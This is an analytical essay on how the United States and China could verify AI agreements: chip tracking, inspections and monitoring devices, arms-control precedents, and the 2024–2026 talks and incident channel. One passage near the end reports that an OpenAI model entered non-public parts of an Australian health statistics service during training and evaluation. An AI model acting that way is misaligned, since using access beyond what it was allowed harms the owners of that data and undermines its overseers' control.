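Iraq kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security, even after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes. Saddam had reason to obstruct them, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. They could make the same mistake if China closed a data centre to inspectors to protect secret but permitted military work.

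In the missile talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. But better inspection methods may not fully explain the 1987 treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks, and Soviet leaders had decided that their generals' objections to inspections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting the country.

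### What there is to check in AI

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on chips, which are easier to count than data or algorithms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check any activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would need to answer three questions:

- Do the sites a country has declared contain the chips it reports?
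- Does it have other large sites, or many small ones, that it has not declared?
- What are the declared sites doing?

Inspectors need to know what a data centre is being used for, because the same one can run a chatbot one week and train a forbidden model the next. A state that wants to cheat will also look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of noticing misuse at a declared site but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, it will build a hidden one.

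| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Missing chips that might supply a hidden site | Basic checks are possible now, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Site inspections | How many chips a site has, and signs of tampering | Usable now |
| Features built into chips | Which models, code and data the chips used | Available on some chips, but not secure enough against a major power |
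| Devices attached to chips or networks | Undeclared work at a declared site | Small pilots |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any kind of violation | Usable now, but of uncertain reliability |

Inspectors would track random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on exported chips, using site visits and remote video inspections. Visits need no new technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Satellites can help inspectors choose sites, though they may miss a data centre that is underground or spread over many small buildings.

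Chips can also help with the checking. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which can run an agreed program on private data and certify the result without revealing the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies' chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia sold almost that many chips in 2023 alone.

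Separate devices would avoid some of these problems. A network tap could record a sample of the data passing between chips, and a power meter could show whether the chips were being used more heavily than their owner claimed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new chip features would take years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment around the chips.

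Work on verification is still at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which covers one rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes tests by the start-up Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records network traffic, but the paper doesn't address hidden sites.

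People may reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so many people could reveal a large secret project. As AI takes over more of the research, a state that cheats will need fewer people, leaving fewer who could report the violation.

### Protecting secrets during checks

Harack and colleagues propose a way to check compliance while revealing less. A data centre's hardware would produce a short code for each piece of data it used, identifying the data without disclosing it. The owner would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the codes and run the agreed tests, and only the results would leave the building.

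With monitoring devices, checks could be much more thorough before they put the inspected country at risk. Some risk would remain, because a device could contain a hidden means of spying or sabotage, and a country that fears an attack on its AI programme will be especially wary of letting its rival install one. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public design, then take apart a random sample of the devices.

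Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. They see little prospect of detailed checks on AI-enabled weapons, which armed forces would have to open to inspection. That makes it harder to check promises like the one Presidents Trump and Xi made in November 2026 to keep people in charge of military AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how to carry out that promise.

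### Why a fixed limit wears out

An agreement could set a limit on computing power and require checks on anyone able to exceed it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses how states might enforce such a limit on specialised AI chips, leaving aside the chips in consumer devices. But a fixed limit becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using a model to reach a given score on AI tests had been falling about 13-fold a year. The estimate doesn't show how quickly the computing needed to train such a model is falling. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If that number fell 13-fold a year, about 600 chips would be enough after two years. If it fell only threefold a year, about 400 would be enough after five.

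Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect many smaller sites, including those of universities and ordinary companies. Deterring cheating would require more openness, but the most that is safe might decrease because inspectors would see more unrelated secrets. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit is likely to work indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can prepare defences before others can build the same systems. Limits on chip production could buy more time, but would have serious drawbacks.

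### Missile defences and biological weapons

How states can check compliance with an arms control agreement depends on what it limits. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, for example, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, and a later amendment reduced this to one. Neither country had to admit inspectors. Each used its own satellites to check that the other complied, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything the treaty limited from them.

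This worked because a national missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied breaking the treaty, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated. Easy checking was only one reason for the treaty. Maurer (2018) shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time.

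The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A large workforce therefore does not guarantee that someone will reveal a violation in time.

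Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American defence and commercial secrets at risk.

The data centres that train frontier models are large, slow to build and hard to hide from satellites, like missile-defence radars. Their use is harder to check because the same computers can serve civilian or military purposes, just as the same biological equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. A finished model is also easy to copy and hide, like a germ culture. As costs fall, developers will need fewer large buildings, and AI as a whole will become harder to monitor, as biological weapons are.

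Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which verification has worked before. That might be true of a secret government project, but it is harder to believe of today's frontier companies, which use the same chips and staff to develop their most advanced systems and their commercial products.

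### Catching a cheat in time

Inspectors can miss some violations as long as they make it likely enough that a state will learn of its rival's cheating while it can still respond. The 1987 missile treaty left room for the Soviet Union to hide some violations, but American officials accepted it because they expected to detect any that mattered.

The same inspections protect a country much less if a rival can finish a secret AI project quickly. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering the project, and the country they protect needs two months to respond. If the project takes a year, they have an 89 per cent chance of finding it in time. If it takes three months, they have only a 20 per cent chance. If AI did research ten times faster than people, a year's work would take about five weeks, and the country could not respond in time even if inspectors discovered the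 project immediately.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring were perfect and revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however quickly that state could cheat. Its rival would learn of the cheating at once and be no worse off than if there had been no deal. In an appendix, they show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm. But AI monitoring is far from perfect, and a country that had dismantled its own project to comply might need months to restart it.

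Governments could gain time by setting limits well below the level they fear, so that a cheat would take longer to reach it. They could also prepare their responses in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then a closer inspection, and if necessary a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers.

Faster responses leave less time to rule out false alarms. If inspectors watched 200 sites and each site had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every month, they could expect about two a month. A rule that shut down every suspect site immediately would stop some cheats early, but would also let either country interrupt the other's legitimate work by raising suspicions about it.

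## What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. American officials also said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The two governments had not agreed to limit AI development, so there were no limits for inspectors to check.

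### What talks can do without binding terms

Governments can benefit from talks even if neither side makes concessions. They can compare ways of testing AI systems, agree on which incidents are dangerous enough to report, and explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack. Officials who meet regularly also learn what the other side might accept in a firmer agreement.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow helped in some of these ways. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast some of his over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Four years later, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. American carriers sent aircraft towards it, and President Johnson used the link to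 tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, before they had settled which events to report on it. They didn't agree until 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk war. A channel can therefore be useful before its rules are complete. But it doesn't stop an arms race. The Soviet Union had about three times as many nuclear warheads in 1971 as in 1963.

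Warnings about AI incidents may arrive more slowly than warnings about nuclear ones. The superpowers' armed forces controlled their nuclear weapons, but private companies develop most frontier AI. A company would have to notice an incident and tell its government before that government could warn anyone else.

A warning channel also makes silence evidence of an attack. Suppose an AI system knocks out part of a power grid, and the country's government thinks a foreign accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If its rival would send a warning after eight in ten accidents but only two in ten attacks, a warning raises the chance that it was an accident to 80 per cent. Silence lowers that chance to 20 per cent, so a government that is too slow or embarrassed to report a real accident will look guilty. If unclear rules meant that the rival reported only four in ten accidents, and it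 still sent warnings after two in ten attacks, a warning would raise the chance to 67 per cent and silence would lower it to 43 per cent.

### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

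According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), one problem was that the United States sent technical experts to the talks while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted from the dangers of AI to politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two governments also had different aims, with China treating the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, and the United States wanting a specialised channel for managing risks.

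In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before new talks began in 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement. Each government had its own reasons for the policy and did not make it conditional on the other's policy. They negotiated only when and how to announce it.

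The Geneva channel did not continue after the American presidency changed hands in January 2025, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the United States had staffed it. By September 2026 the two governments had gone more than two years without official AI talks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes this gap as remarkable given how fast AI was advancing.

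### How the talks resumed

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. The company did not release the model to the public, but let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use it to strengthen their defences. It also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials therefore knew that an American company had a powerful tool for finding software weaknesses and that China could not use it.

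Trump visited Beijing in May, and he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", which include criminals and terrorists.

Experts disagreed about what the talks should try to achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would limit China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. The analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a way to manage crises, with red lines on matters such as cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas too ambitious. They wanted technical experts to exchange methods for testing AI and making it safer, without making either government's actions depend on the other's.

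MacCarthy and Schonander's approach suits dangers that each government would want to reduce anyway, such as terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon. It is much less suited to slowing an AI race, which neither government is likely to do alone. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

Expectations were low before the first meeting. In July, Triolo predicted that officials might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The United States proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security (Stan,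 *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

### What each government announced in September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

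| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Keeps "AI" and lists no such agreement |

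The difference in names probably matters little, since the US government uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but it could cause confusion later. An American official who proposed a rule for "super intelligence" might mean it to cover all AI, including chatbots, while a Chinese counterpart might think it covered only machines far more capable than people.

Chinese officials described a broader understanding that included a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises. According to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), foreign minister Wang Yi said the presidents had also agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, which goes further than exchanging views.

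American officials were more guarded. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But a week later the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert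 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Accounts of what they agreed about AI differ considerably.

Bessent gave the clearest American account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

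China's official account is vaguer. According to the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remained under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment, and did not mention military decisions. It also reported that the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

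BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief summary on a news aggregator, reports that the United States and China agreed on "minimum guardrails". But on 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint guardrails, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). If that report is accurate, Trump's words suggest that they had not yet chosen any.

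This is compatible with Trump's rejection of global regulation, which Euronews reported on the day of the meeting. A president can refuse rules written by many countries and still be willing to work out a few precautions with China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he also said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

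It is also unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place separately. The Korea Times had interpreted the September promise as referring to the Shenzhen meeting itself, and Bessent had said the summit would advance the new dialogue. The two presidents met for an hour and also discussed Iran, farm products and Taiwan, which would have left little time for a technical discussion of AI incidents.

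### Competition alongside the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The H200 remained the best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, although Bessent said they had ordered few.

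The United States has restricted access to AI models too. In June it ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5, but in July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. American officials were preparing to discuss cyber dangers with China while withholding one of the best tools for defending against them. They had reason to withhold it, since the same model could help China attack.

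China has begun to restrict its own AI exports. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps, and it exempts technology already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

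The Chinese draft proposal slightly weakens one reason for thinking that China is not racing. Rendall and colleagues had seen no sign of the tight technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. The proposal is far looser than those controls, but it suggests that officials in Beijing now think some Chinese AI is worth keeping from rivals.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and even McGuire, who favours tighter controls, agrees. Leaving these controls out protects the talks from an argument that neither side is likely to win, but it also means the talks can't address the measures that most make China fear being left behind.

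### How much the agreements reveal

Most of what the United States and China have agreed consists of statements that required little sacrifice, so a hostile government could have made them too. Neither government wants a machine to launch its nuclear missiles, so neither gave up much by agreeing in Lima that humans should control that decision. The statement was still slightly informative about China, because China had not joined the United States, Britain and France when they made similar commitments in 2022.

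The promise about military AI is harder to interpret. An officer who spends a minute approving a long list of targets that an AI system has chosen is "involved" in the decision. Neither government has said what makes a military action "major". The promise might still help officers in either country who want to resist pressure to automate too much, but it gives neither country much reason to feel safer.

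Agreeing to hold talks also required little of either government. A government planning to dominate its rival would still be willing to attend, if only to learn how far the rival had got. Sharing a useful testing method would be somewhat better evidence that a government had no such plan, because it would help the rival keep control of its AI.

The incident channel has the best chance of changing what governments do. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A channel also works only if both sides are willing to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

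The first alert that embarrasses its sender would reveal more than any statement so far. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during training and evaluation in June 2026. If a model had done the same to a Chinese service, a prompt American warning would have exposed a failure at a leading American company. A government that wanted to hide what its AI could do would be reluctant to send such a warning.

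Unlike talk, chip restrictions cost American companies sales, so China has reason to take them as evidence that the United States wants to hold it back. But the November measures came soon after the scandal over Jensen Huang's alleged Chinese ties, so American officials may have been responding partly to pressure at home. If Chinese companies were ordering few H200s anyway, the lost sales may also have been small.

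Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip restrictions. This suggests that he valued a stable relationship enough not to cancel, though as the summit's host he would also have faced consequences for turning Trump away.

### Why the two governments agreed

Fear of accidents and misuse best explains what the governments chose to discuss. In May 2026 Trump's diplomatic team wanted channels to avoid accidental conflict, according to press reports summarised by Fudan University. Bessent's early concern with non-state actors came a few weeks after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. Both governments have reason to fear criminals with tools like Mythos, even if they don't trust each other.

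Fear doesn't fully explain the timing, because experts had warned about AI incidents throughout the two years without official talks. By May 2026 Trump and Xi had also moved from a trade war to a truce, which made new agreements easier. The Mythos announcement and the improvement in relations came too close together for anyone to say confidently which mattered more.

Trade shaped the talks. The Treasury secretary led them for the United States and raised AI in the same meetings as tariffs. The September summit also produced a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027. A government that hopes for a trade deal has a reason to agree on AI, especially when it has to give up little.

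Leaders' politics may help explain why the promises are so vague. Trump and Xi could announce a dialogue at a summit without first settling the difficult details. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thought both sides might start with something easy, such as farm trade, which could also help Trump after his party's midterm losses. Chen considered AI and chips much more contentious.

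According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought the United States wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's public confidence in the American lead, but it shows how an offer to talk can look like weakness to the other side.

Unofficial talks between experts helped maintain some contact. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held a dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) reports that participants in another unofficial dialogue agreed in October 2025 that AI poses risks no single country can handle alone.

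Such experts can discuss ideas before officials are ready to adopt them. In one paper, Tsinghua CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests looking for red lines that both countries could accept. In a June 2026 report, it warned that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. The two governments agreed on an incident channel three months later. The experts may have influenced them, but officials could have had the same idea on their own, since the Moscow hotline was an obvious precedent.

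Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may decide the future of the trade truce. If the truce later collapses but the two governments still staff the AI channel and agree on what to report, fear of incidents will seem a stronger motive than trade. If the channel lapses too, as the Geneva talks did, it probably depended on good relations.
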